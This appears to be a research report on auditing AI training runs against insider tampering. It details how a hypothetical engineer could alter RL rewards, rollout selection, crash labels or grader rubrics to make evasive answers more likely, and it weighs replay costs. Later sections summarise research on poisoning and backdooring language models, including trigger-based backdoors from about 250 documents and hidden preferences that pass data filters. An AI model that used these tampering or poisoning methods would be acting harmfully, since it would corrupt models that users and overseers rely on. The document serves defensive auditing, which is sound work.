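A typical reinforcement-learning step compares several rollouts for the same prompt and favours those that scored above the group's average. To repeat the step, an auditor needs eight kinds of record:

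1. Prompts. The log holds each prompt and its place in the run.
2. Tokens. A trainer that receives only text has to split it into tokens again, and may split it differently. The log should hold the original token numbers and mark which ones the model wrote.
3. Randomness. Each request needs its sampling settings and seed. Hatta lists the random numbers actually drawn separately from the seed, because they also depend on how the software schedules parallel workers.
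4. Weights. The log identifies the weight version behind every part of a rollout. DeepSeek generates rollouts with weights rounded to four bits while the trainer updates a 32-bit copy, so the auditor has to repeat the rounding too.
5. Arithmetic. The lab either uses batch-invariant kernels or records which requests shared each batch, and with which kernels.
6. Scores. These need the grader's code or weights, its rubric, its own seed and its full output.
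7. Outside responses. The log holds every web page, tool result and human judgment that affected a rollout or its score.
8. Selection. The log lists the rollouts in each update, in order, and those the software threw away, with the reason.

In models with many experts, a rounding difference can send a token to one expert during the rollout and another during training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) found that the choice of expert can differ even between repeated passes under identical conditions, and proposed recording the experts chosen during the rollout and reusing them in training. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for post-training very large models, puts this record at about 60 MB for a 32,000-token rollout, so a thousand such rollouts would need about 60 GB.

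Recording scores is also more complicated when the grader is a model. For tasks without a clear right answer, DeepSeek uses the model being trained as its own judge, with written rubrics. The judge changes at every update, so the log must also include which version of the weights produced each score.

It is easy to overlook how rollouts are selected for training. Miles discards a group of rollouts if generation takes too long, if a filter rejects the group, or if the weights that generated it are too old. A user can replace the component that does this by pointing the software at another file. The engineer could use this option to drop every group in which frank answers about her favourite company scored well. The remaining rollouts and their scores would all be genuine, so the auditor could see the bias only by looking at the discarded groups.

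An insider could also tamper with training through false crash reports. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model with about 750 billion weights, describes removing rollouts whose test environment crashed. If more than half of a group of rollouts is still valid, the software repeats some of the valid ones to replace those removed. Someone who could label unwanted rollouts as crashes would therefore remove them and give some of the others double weight.

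### One altered reward, and what would catch it

An auditor can replay the updates by feeding the logged rollouts and rewards into the trainer and comparing the resulting weights with the recorded ones. She can also regenerate the data by using the recorded model to generate the rollouts again and the recorded grader to rescore them.

Suppose the prompt is "What do customers dislike about Company X's products?" The model writes four answers, and a judge gives each one 0 or 1. *GLM-5*'s objective for training agents subtracts the group's average from each reward, and the result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. The engineer changes the reward for answer C from 0 to 1:

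| Answer | True reward | Advantage | Altered reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A names the faults | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| B names the faults | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C changes the subject | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| D is nonsense | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |

Training now makes the evasive answer more likely instead of less. Which check exposes her depends on where she interferes:

| What the engineer does | Replay the updates | Write the rollouts again | Score them again |
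|---|---|---|---|
| Changes C's reward inside the trainer, after the log recorded 0 | Mismatch | Match | Match |
| Changes C's reward before it reaches the log | Match | Match | Mismatch |
| Leaves the reward alone and replaces C's text with her own | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Adds a sentence to the judge's rubric | Match | Match | Match |

In the last row, all three checks use her rubric, so they reproduce her result. The auditor would have to compare the rubric's hash with that of the version the lab approved, which falls under claim 3.

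The probabilities in the log need checking too. The trainer in *GLM-5* divides the current probability of each token by the one recorded during the rollout, and ignores the token if the ratio is too far from 1. If the current probability is 0.31 and the recorded one is 0.30, the ratio is 1.03 and the token is used. If the engineer changes the recorded value to 0.10, the ratio becomes 3.1 and the model learns nothing from that token. Replaying the updates from the altered log would give the same result, but recalculating the old probability would reveal the change.

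### Checking a rollout without writing it again

If the auditor has the seed, she can check a finished rollout faster than the model generated it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a suitable sampling method. The software calculates a noise value for each candidate token from the seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If "reliable" has a score of −0.5 and "flawed" has −1.2, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 1.1, the totals are −0.4 and −0.1, so the model outputs "flawed".

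A model has to write a rollout one token at a time, but it can score every position of a finished text in one pass. The auditor then adds the seeded noise to these scores and checks that each recorded token had the highest total. The engineer's replacement for answer C would almost certainly fail this check within a few words. The lab has to fix the noise seeds in advance, as with the seed for the order of the data. Otherwise the engineer could try many seeds, keep the four rollouts she liked best, and pass every check.

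The single pass has to give nearly the same scores as the original rollout, but it often doesn't. In *ScaleRLT*, Lu, Ni and Li (2026) tested this on a model with 1.4 billion weights that runs the same layers several times for each token. With 32-bit weights and 4,096-token rollouts, about 18 per cent of tokens exceeded their strict limit on differences in log-probability. With 16-bit weights, nearly all tokens did, and the largest difference was 1.6, a factor of about five in probability.

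When Lu and colleagues instead repeated the original batches with the same schedule and kernels, all 195 test configurations matched bit for bit. The match failed when they replayed a request alone. An auditor who wants to check one rollout exactly therefore has to repeat its whole batch, unless the kernels are batch-invariant. Replay took 86 to 96 per cent as long as generating the rollouts.

Projects that get rollouts from machines they don't trust use tests that take less compute than re-running the rollouts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes one that checks a rollout up to 100 times faster than the worker generated it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes another, which stores a four-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for each token. Both tests are meant to expose workers that used an outdated or altered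 checkpoint. The second test allows for differences between GPUs, so a lightly altered checkpoint might still pass.

### Which runs have matched bit for bit

LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang inference engine, worked with the developers of slime, a reinforcement-learning framework, to make a whole run repeatable. They trained the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B twice and got identical training curves. For inference, they used batch-invariant kernels and seeded sampling. For training, they used deterministic mode, with an older attention kernel and a fixed order for adding numbers from different GPUs.

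Inference was 34 per cent slower on average, and LMSYS recommended the setting mainly for debugging. At the time, it worked only for dense models split over at most two GPUs. Two partial sums give the same total in either order, but the order can change the total when there are three or more. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this problem, which also arises when the rollout servers and the trainer split a model over different numbers of GPUs.

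vLLM, another inference engine, and TorchTitan, a training library, solved a related problem. Even if each engine is deterministic on its own, the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an audit of every kernel in the forward pass, after which the two engines agreed bit for bit on Qwen3 1.7B. The model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward, but the run was 2.4 times slower. It also alternated between generating and training on a single machine, which vLLM says is uncommon in large runs.

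An auditor can check for this kind of match without recalculating the probabilities, because the trainer already does so. If the recalculated probabilities equal the logged ones exactly, the logged ones came from the same weights. Lu and colleagues made an exact match a condition of training, and all 120 checks in their main tests on eight GPUs passed. A match doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because the engineer could write an answer herself and run the model to get valid probabilities for it.

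PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports a sixfold speedup for the TorchTitan software on a model with 0.6 billion weights, cutting the time for ten training steps from 446 seconds to 70. The trainer and the generator now share one definition of the model, so developers don't have to keep two copies consistent. The trainer and generator can already match exactly, but a compiler mode that preserves this match is still future work, so the full speedup and the exact match may not yet be available together.

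A third framework, verl, also offers repeatable runs. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) reports that throughput typically falls by 10 to 30 per cent. The loss can be much greater with a reward model, which has to score answers one at a time. If an operation has no deterministic version, verl prints a warning and continues, whereas slime's configuration stops the run, which an auditor would prefer.

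| System | Model | What matched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang and slime | Qwen3-8B | Training curves of two runs | Inference 34% slower on average |
| vLLM and TorchTitan | Qwen3 1.7B | Token probabilities in the two engines | Run 2.4 times slower |
| verl | Test script for a 0.5B model and a 1B reward model | Reward curves of two runs | 10–30% lower throughput, more with a reward model |
| ScaleRLT | Ouro 1.4B | Rollout probabilities and their replay | Replay takes 0.86–0.96 of rollout time |
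| DeepSeek's V4 system | 1.6 trillion weights | No comparison of repeated runs published | "Minimal", with no figure |

Identical curves are weaker evidence than identical weights, because a small difference might not be visible in a plot. For an audit, the lab would need to hash the weights and optimizer state after each update. DeepSeek's system is the only one in the table at frontier scale, but the company hasn't shown that a second reinforcement-learning run produces the same model.

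Some researchers still consider determinism too slow. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trained a 14-billion-weight model, rejected determinism because of an estimated slowdown of three to five times. The measured overheads in the table are lower, though they come from smaller models.

No one appears to have published a case of outsiders reproducing a released model's entire post-training bit for bit. The closest public material may be a script in slime's *Reproducibility* guide, with settings for a deterministic run of Qwen2.5 0.5B on a set of school mathematics problems. Marin's Snowball has a much fuller public record, but no guarantee that a re-run would match bit for bit.

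### Asynchronous and tool-using runs

Large labs often run generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, so that one slow rollout doesn't hold everything up. Small differences in timing then decide which weights produce each part of a rollout and which rollouts go into each update, so a run that is simply started again would soon diverge from the original. RadixArk used Miles to train GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, in this way on command-line coding tasks. With 64 GPUs, the median step took 263 seconds over the first 30 measured steps.

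Hu and colleagues say that runs with several rounds of tool use can't be made bitwise reproducible, because a tool may take two seconds in one run and three in the next, which changes the order in which requests reach the servers. But they want two independent runs to match, which is more than an auditor needs. She has the log of the first run and can put the rollouts in the recorded order, however long the tools take.

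Suppose the trainer is at version 120 and one group contains text from versions 115 to 118. Both *GLM-5* and Miles measure the group's age from its oldest version, here five updates, and discard it if that exceeds a limit. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Load a saved checkpoint and replay the updates in order, using the logged rollouts.
2. Compare the hash after each update, and keep the most recent versions of the weights.
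3. To regenerate the group, write each part with the version named in the log, and switch versions at the same token.

With a limit of five, the auditor never needs more than six versions of the weights at once. She recreates them as she replays the updates, so she doesn't need to store the long history of checkpoints that *GLM-5* calls infeasible to keep for calculating probabilities during training. She also needs to know whether the server kept its stored intermediate results for earlier tokens or recalculated them when new weights arrived in the middle of a rollout, because this may affect the next token.

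A lab that wants to check rollouts without replaying the updates could store only the weights that change between versions. Hugging Face found that about 99 per cent of 16-bit weights stay exactly the same from one reinforcement-learning step to the next. Storing only the changes reduced each version of a model with 0.6 billion weights from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB. At the same ratio, GLM-5.2 would need roughly 25 to 43 GB per version instead of 1.5 TB. These files would be enough to regenerate rollouts, but replaying the updates also requires the trainer's more precise weights and its optimizer state.

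DeepSeek already keeps much of the necessary record, because its scheduler can interrupt any job. The company logs each new token immediately, so an interrupted rollout can continue where it stopped. Restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning would favour short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. An insider who could interrupt jobs might exploit the same effect to discard rollouts she disliked, so the log should also record interruptions.

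*DeepSeek-V4* also describes a log of every command that the model runs in its test environments, along with the results. After an interruption, the system replays the saved results so that it doesn't repeat commands that should run only once. For an audit, this has the same limitation as replaying the updates, because it would reproduce a forged result. The auditor has to rerun at least some commands in a copy of the original environment, which works for compiling a program but not for searching the live web.

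Work on auditing finished agents uses similar ideas. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records every input that could vary and re-executes the rest. The recorded inputs include answers from hosted models, because the same request may get a different answer later. *NovaFabric* (2026) has an exact mode that reruns an agent with the same weights, data and software, but the output is byte-identical only if the original run was deterministic. Neither system replays the training updates, though both could help with the part of the log that covers tools.

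The log can be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. Agent software sometimes rewrites earlier messages before sending them back, so Miles checks whether each rewritten message matches the one it stored. The loosest setting for this check compares only the visible text and ignores tool calls. Training may then use a tool call that the agent never made. An auditor should treat that setting as part of the code that needs approval.

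### Signing what nobody can regenerate

A labeller may answer the same question differently a year later, and a web page may change within minutes. The lab therefore needs the people or machines that supply these inputs to sign them before anyone on the training team can edit them.

For a preference label, the signed record could contain the hash of the prompt, the hashes of the two answers in the order shown, the choice, the date and a serial number. The labeller or the labelling company would keep the private key. If the engineer flipped a label in the lab's database, the signature would no longer match, and if she deleted one, its serial number would be missing. The company could also send the auditor one root hash for each day's labels. *GLM-5* used mathematics and science questions developed with outside annotation companies, as well as answers written by human experts, and the same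 method would work for both.

Most websites don't sign their pages, so the nearest substitute is a gateway run by people outside the training team. The gateway would be the training machines' only route to the internet. It would store the response to every request from a rollout and sign it together with the address and the time. It could also record answers from hosted models that act as judges.

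Graders inside the lab should sign their scores too. In the example above, the engineer changed C's reward before it reached the log, and the auditor had to run the judge again to detect the change. If the judge ran on a separate machine and signed each score, the trainer could reject the altered reward immediately.

The engineer could still pay a labeller, or put up a web page and wait for the model to find it, and the signatures would be valid. Investigators could at least use the signatures to identify which labeller or page to look at.

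### Teacher models belong in the record

DeepSeek trains each specialist with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distils the specialists into its final model. During distillation, the final model generates the text, and at each step a specialist assigns a probability to every possible next token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. To replay this stage, the auditor needs the text, the specialists' weights and the importance DeepSeek gave each specialist.

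Suppose the engineer's two hundred conversations went into the coding specialist. A replay of the final stage would still match, because the declared teachers did produce the final model. To find them, the auditor has to trace every teacher back to the base checkpoint. Ten teachers with two training stages each would add 20 earlier records to the one for the final stage. In *GLM-5*, the teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages of the same pipeline, so one altered checkpoint could influence the model twice, as the starting point for the next stage and later as a teacher.

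Teachers can also write training data, as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS did for Rufus-Air. Auditors can't fully check this data by reading it, because model-written data can pass on traits that no reader would notice. For each batch, the record should contain the teacher's hash, the prompts, the sampling settings, the seeds and the rule for choosing among the teacher's answers, since labs often generate several and keep the best. Both teachers have public weights, so an auditor with a complete record could regenerate a sample of their answers.

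That isn't possible with a closed model, which its provider may change or withdraw. The lab can only keep the responses, ideally signed by the provider, and can't trace the lineage any further. Closed models can also influence training without writing any of the data. *GLM-5* concentrated on problems that its predecessor rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could solve. To check that selection, an auditor would need the closed models' answers to both the selected and the rejected problems.

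## What it would cost to rebuild a frontier checkpoint

An auditor with a complete record of a model's lineage still needs enough computing power to repeat the training. DeepSeek's larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a good example because the paper *DeepSeek-V4* gives the main figures. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

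### From tokens to GPU-hours

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. Two of them belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass. For this model that gives

6 × (49 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (33 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

An H100 GPU can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run would take 6.7 million GPU-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 GPUs.

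Forty per cent is achievable but not guaranteed. Donaghy and colleagues measured 40.5 per cent for standard PyTorch on one machine with eight H100s, and 26.6 per cent on six machines with a slow network. At the lower figure, the run would need 10.1 million GPU-hours. The rule of six also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other. That work grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained on texts of up to a million tokens. But DeepSeek also used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the model, and an H100 is roughly twice as fast at that. The estimate could easily be off by half in either direction.

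### What a GPU-hour costs

An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, repeating the pretraining would cost about $20 million, and repeating Open-1B's whole run, which used 48 GPUs for 29.5 days, would cost about $100,000.

Other price measures don't change the estimate much. The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at $2.82. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At these prices, rebuilding the checkpoint would cost $18 million to $24 million.

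The type of chip affects the cost more. The H100 is only a stand-in here, since the auditor normally needs the same GPU model as the lab. NVIDIA's newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour on the same November day. It is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at the same efficiency the re-run would cost about $29 million.

A re-run on the same kind of cluster costs little more than the original training. DeepSeek describes the overhead of its deterministic kernels as minimal, and even the 10 per cent at the top of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate would add only $2 million. Software that gives the same bits on any hardware made Open-1B five to seven times slower, which would raise the cost of repeating the pretraining to $100–140 million.

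The auditor's re-run can match the original bit for bit only if both use the same slow arithmetic, so the slowdown would apply to both runs. Pretraining and one complete re-run would together cost between $200 million and $280 million, compared with about $40 million on matching clusters. Gensyn measured this slowdown on a small model in which every weight is active for every token, and nobody has published a figure for a model that sends tokens to experts on different GPUs.

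### Four ways to spend the money

Most audits would repeat only part of the run. The table shows the cost of four options at $2.95 an hour, assuming that post-training used a tenth as much computation as pretraining and that the slowdown is the same in both.

| What the auditor re-runs | H100-hours | Same kind of cluster | Any hardware | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including post-training | 7.4 million | $22 million | $110–150 million | Harmful data that the lab declared |
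| Post-training only | 670,000 | $2 million | $10–14 million | Tampering with the base checkpoint |
| A random 1% of pretraining steps | 67,000 | $200,000 | $1.0–1.4 million | Most changes confined to a few steps |
| One disputed interval of 1,000 pretraining steps | 19,000 | $57,000 | $280,000–400,000 | Anything that nobody has questioned |

Harmful data that the lab declared would get past the other three options too.

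If the lab has only a few million dollars for audits, the money is best spent on repeating all of post-training, because insiders have the most access there. Repeating a random 1 per cent of steps would cost a tenth as much but would miss a single false step 99 times in 100.

Re-running a disputed interval takes little compute because the auditor already knows roughly where to look. An access log might show that an engineer opened the training folder on a certain night, or a checkpoint's hash might differ from the signed one. The auditor then repeats only the steps around that event. A lab that relied on this option alone would never investigate a change that left no other trace.

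Checking one randomly sampled step can also mean repeating every step since the last checkpoint, as with Open-1B. The auditor should therefore choose whole intervals between checkpoints at random, or use a system like Training Witnesses that copies the training state during the run.

### Post-training's growing share

Few developers publish how they divide their computing between pretraining and post-training, but in the published figures, post-training's share rose quickly in 2025. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that post-training its V3 model took 5,000 of a total 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about 0.2 per cent. A year later, it reported that post-training V3.2 cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining. In July 2025, xAI said it had run Grok 4's reinforcement learning at pretraining scale.

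V4's post-training largely follows V3.2's, except that DeepSeek replaced one stage of reinforcement learning with distillation. Ten per cent is therefore a reasonable starting point for V4, but the true figure could be much higher because DeepSeek had to train more than ten specialists first.

If post-training uses r times as much computation as pretraining, repeating it costs r × $20 million and makes up r/(1 + r) of a full re-run:

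| Post-training compared with pretraining | Post-training only | Full re-run | Post-training's share of the full re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $40,000 | $20 million | 0.2% |
| 10% | $2 million | $22 million | 9% |
| 50% | $10 million | $30 million | 33% |
| 100% | $20 million | $40 million | 50% |

If post-training costs 0.2 per cent as much as pretraining, a lab could repeat it after every release at negligible expense. The case for sampling or for checking during the run is stronger if the figure is 100 per cent, because repeating post-training would then cost as much as repeating pretraining.

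In reinforcement learning, the auditor can save some of this money by checking the logged rollouts in a single forward pass instead of generating them again. This check takes two operations per active weight per token, and repeating the training update takes six.

If a lab spends 70 per cent of its post-training GPU time generating rollouts and the rest on updates, repeating the updates would cost the auditor 30 per cent of the original bill. Checking the rollouts in a single pass would add about 10 per cent, for a total of about 40 per cent. At r = 10 per cent, this reduces the cost from $2 million to $800,000. An exact check of this kind depends on batch-invariant kernels like DeepSeek's.

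### Storage

V4-Pro's weights take up 3.2 TB at two bytes each. Storing them at every step of a 100,000-step run would therefore take 320 PB, or 3.2 PB if they were stored only every 100 steps.

DeepSeek's run used 33 trillion tokens in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens, so it took at least 350,000 steps. An exact replay also needs the higher-precision weights used in training, at four bytes each, and the optimizer state. DeepSeek's optimizer, Muon, stores one additional number for nearly every weight. If that number also takes four bytes, a full checkpoint is 12.8 TB. The more common AdamW optimizer stores two numbers per weight and would need 19.2 TB.

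| What the lab keeps | Per checkpoint | Every step | One step in 100 | One step in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 3.2 TB | 1,120 PB | 11 PB | 1.1 PB |
| Precise weights and optimizer state | 12.8 TB | 4,480 PB | 45 PB | 4.5 PB |
| The same, plus gradients | 19.2 TB | 6,720 PB | 67 PB | 6.7 PB |

The bottom row is close to the fullest record that Banerjee and Aarne consider, with weights, gradients and optimizer state for every step. They expect it to create "major storage bottlenecks". At $20 per terabyte per month, roughly an ordinary cloud price, storing it for one month would cost $134 million, more than six times as much as repeating the entire pretraining. On 10,000 GPUs a step takes about seven seconds, so the lab would also have to write nearly 3 TB every second.

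Gradients aren't worth storing, since a replay recalculates them. A 32-byte hash for each of the 350,000 steps adds up to only 11 MB, so a sensible lab would hash every step and save full checkpoints far less often.

How often depends on the number of intervals it expects to replay. One checkpoint costs about $3,070 a year to store, and one step costs $57 to repeat. If the lab saves a checkpoint every n steps and replays k intervals, the bill for the first year is

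(350,000/n) × $3,070 + k × n × $57

which is lowest when n is about √(350,000 × 3,070/(57k)). For ten replays, that gives a checkpoint every 1,400 steps or so:

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for a year | Ten replays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10.7 million | $57,000 | $10.8 million |
| 1,000 | $1.1 million | $570,000 | $1.6 million |
| 10,000 | $110,000 | $5.7 million | $5.8 million |

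Gensyn's choice of one checkpoint per 100 steps suits a small model with many volunteer auditors. Saving checkpoints that often for a model a thousand times larger would waste millions of dollars a year unless the lab expected about two thousand replays. The lab could also start with closely spaced checkpoints and delete most of them once the intervals between them have passed a replay.

One of DeepSeek's techniques makes a checkpoint harder to rebuild. When the training loss jumps, the system goes back a few steps and then, for a while, uses an older version of the weights to choose the experts for each token. An auditor who starts from a checkpoint saved during that period needs either the older weights or a log of the choices. She also needs a record of every rollback, or she will repeat steps that the lab threw away.

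### The rest of the record

The training text is small by comparison. At four bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens take up 132 TB, about as much as ten full checkpoints.

Logging a trillion tokens of post-training rollouts, with each token's ID and probability, would add about 8 TB. Recording which experts handled each token takes much more space. V4-Pro routes each token to six experts in each of its 61 layers, so at two bytes per choice the record is about 730 bytes per token, or 0.7 petabytes for the trillion tokens. With batch-invariant kernels, the auditor could recalculate those choices instead of relying on a record.

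Distillation would take the most storage if the lab saved everything. A specialist's scores for all 128,000 or so vocabulary entries take up about 256 KB per token at two bytes each, so a stage with 100 billion tokens would produce 26 petabytes. DeepSeek avoids this during training by keeping only the specialist's final hidden state, 7,168 numbers per token, and recalculating the scores when it needs them. Those hidden states would still fill 1.4 petabytes. The lab doesn't have to save either for an auditor, who can recalculate them from the specialists' weights. Ten specialists of the same size take up only 32 TB.

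Rebuilding a checkpoint from agent training also requires the test environments. DeepSeek's system runs hundreds of thousands of them at once, but the logs of commands and results are fairly small. Ten million rollouts with a megabyte of log each would fill 10 TB. To rerun the commands, the auditor also needs each environment's disk image. DeepSeek stores these images in shared layers, so many environments can use one copy of an operating system. A lab could keep the images for an audit in the same form.

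### Old chips and old software

A lab that wants to replay a run two years later has to keep the right GPUs available. This can be expensive even for old chips, which are still in demand in 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's rental price rose 22 per cent in a month to $3.28 in early September, four years after the chip's release, because companies couldn't get enough newer ones.

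Reserving 1,024 H100s for audits and leaving them idle would forgo about $26 million a year in rent, more than a full re-run costs. The lab would do better to use them for other work that auditors can interrupt. Even a short check would need more than 160 of them, because 160 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each can only just hold V4-Pro's high-precision weights and optimizer state. If the order in which training adds numbers together depends on the size of the original cluster, an auditor also needs either a cluster of that size for two hours per thousand steps, or software that imitates it on fewer machines, as Gensyn's does.

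Keeping the software is cheaper but takes more care. DeepSeek builds many of its kernels with a compiler called TileLang, which follows some of the conventions of NVIDIA's own compiler so that the results can match bit for bit. A later version of either compiler might break the match. TileLang also uses a mathematical solver, with limited resources, to decide which optimizations are safe. If a limit depends on time, the solver could stop earlier on a slower computer, and TileLang could then produce different code. The lab should therefore save the compiled kernels, their source code, the drivers and the libraries. It should also repeat a few recorded steps after every change to the audit machines to check right away that old runs can still be replayed, which costs almost nothing at $57 a step.

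### Delay before release

A full re-run would delay a release by four weeks with 10,000 GPUs, or by more than nine months with 1,000. Re-running post-training at r = 10 per cent would take less than three days on the larger cluster, if the GPUs stayed busy through its many short stages.

Even a short delay can be expensive for a company that is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $25 billion in spring 2026, almost three times the figure a quarter earlier. If a month's delay cost a company of that size 1 per cent of that month's revenue, it would lose $21 million, about as much as the re-run itself would cost.

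The lab can avoid most of the delay by replaying steps while training continues. Training steps have to run in order, but an auditor with saved checkpoints can replay 350 intervals in any order or all at once. A second cluster of the same size could finish the replay a few hours after the first finishes training. A cluster with a tenth of the GPUs could keep up with a random 10 per cent of the intervals.

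Finding a second cluster may be harder than paying for it. SemiAnalysis's price index marks some kinds of H100 rental as sold out from February to April 2026, and in September *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that the supply of GPUs "has gone to zero". A lab that plans to rent 10,000 matching GPUs just before a release may not find them at a price near $2.95. It would have to reserve them when it plans the run, or divert them from its own research.

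### Showing the model to whoever re-runs it

An independent re-run also gives a second group of people, on a second set of machines, access to the lab's secrets. Banerjee and Aarne treat confidentiality and integrity as separate security goals, and here a check on integrity makes confidentiality harder to protect.

Replaying only a sample of training intervals reduces the computing bill but doesn't much reduce the risk of weight theft. Every checkpoint contains the whole model, so an auditor who replays a single interval near the end of the run holds weights almost as valuable as the finished ones. Checkpoints from early in pretraining are worth less to a thief, but an auditor looking for an insider would most want to see the post-training checkpoints, which are worth the most.

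Suppose the lab would lose $1 billion if someone stole its model, and that a re-run elsewhere adds a 1 per cent chance of theft. The expected loss is $10 million, which is half the cost of repeating the pretraining but 50 times the cost of replaying a random 1 per cent of it. For small audits, the expected loss from theft could easily be the largest cost, so a lab could reasonably refuse an outside audit even if the GPU time cost almost nothing.

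Rented machines make theft more likely. Nanos and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a customer of the smaller cloud companies, warning that they "have limited cybersecurity". A lab could instead let the auditor work on a locked cluster in its own building. She would only need to take out the hashes, which total 11 MB for all 350,000 steps. But the lab's own staff would run the building, so this would protect the weights better than the audit.

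The data and the filters that clean it are also secret. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that labs keep their filters confidential and divide the work on them between teams, so that no insider learns how to write examples that pass them all. An auditor who starts from the filtered data can replay the training without seeing any filter. To confirm that the declared filters produced that data, she has to run all of them, and she then knows more about the defences than most of the lab's employees do.

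A company that publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does with V4-Pro, is less exposed. A thief would gain little from the final checkpoint, though the training data and the specialists may still be worth stealing. Gensyn can invite strangers to check the Open-1B run partly because it had nothing left to protect in the model's weights or data.

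## What a perfect record cannot show

Suppose a lab passes every check described so far. Its servers run the signed checkpoint, a full replay reproduces that checkpoint bit for bit, and named people have signed every file of code and data. Claims 1 to 3 are then true, but the model could still contain a backdoor.

Someone outside the lab can also plant training data that a replay won't catch. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model trained on that text, and users could then get past its safeguards. A replay of R1's training would have matched the original run, because the text was part of the data.

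### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

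A hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning when Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the trigger worked. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give chosen phrases a negative slant in a T5 model. The engineer's figure of two hundred conversations is therefore realistic.

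Producing gibberish is among the simplest backdoor behaviours, and more complex ones might need more poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive post-training. Later training is less of an obstacle for an insider who adds her data during post-training, because little training follows.

### Data that passes inspection

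Documents full of gibberish are easy to recognise once somebody opens one, but other experiments used data in which a reader would find nothing wrong.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the lists contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in smaller open ones. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only an adapter.

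Subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and student are different models, which limits the threat. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion wrote short answers to the 52,000 everyday requests in Alpaca, a public dataset. However, models from other families picked up the preference from these answers, even after the researchers had removed every answer in which a word list or an AI judge found a trace of the target.

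They then tried 11 defences on the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when they asked for its favourite president, country and so on. The rate was close to zero when the model was trained on clean data.

| Defence applied to the data | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of examples at random | 80% | 64% | 50% | 33% |
| AI judge that knows the target and the method | 64% | 66% | 56% | 22% |
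| Another model rewrites every answer | 60% | 44% | 44% | 8% |

The word-frequency filters and AI judges each flagged at most 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data, although they caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped only one of four attacks.

Testing the finished model worked better. When Draganov and colleagues asked a model about its preferences, a judge noticed something odd every time, compared with 30 per cent of the time for a clean model. But direct questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

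The engineer could not use this method with two hundred conversations. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of examples. Two hundred of Rufus-Air's nine million would be 0.002 per cent. She would need control over a large part of the dataset, for example by running the teacher model that writes it.

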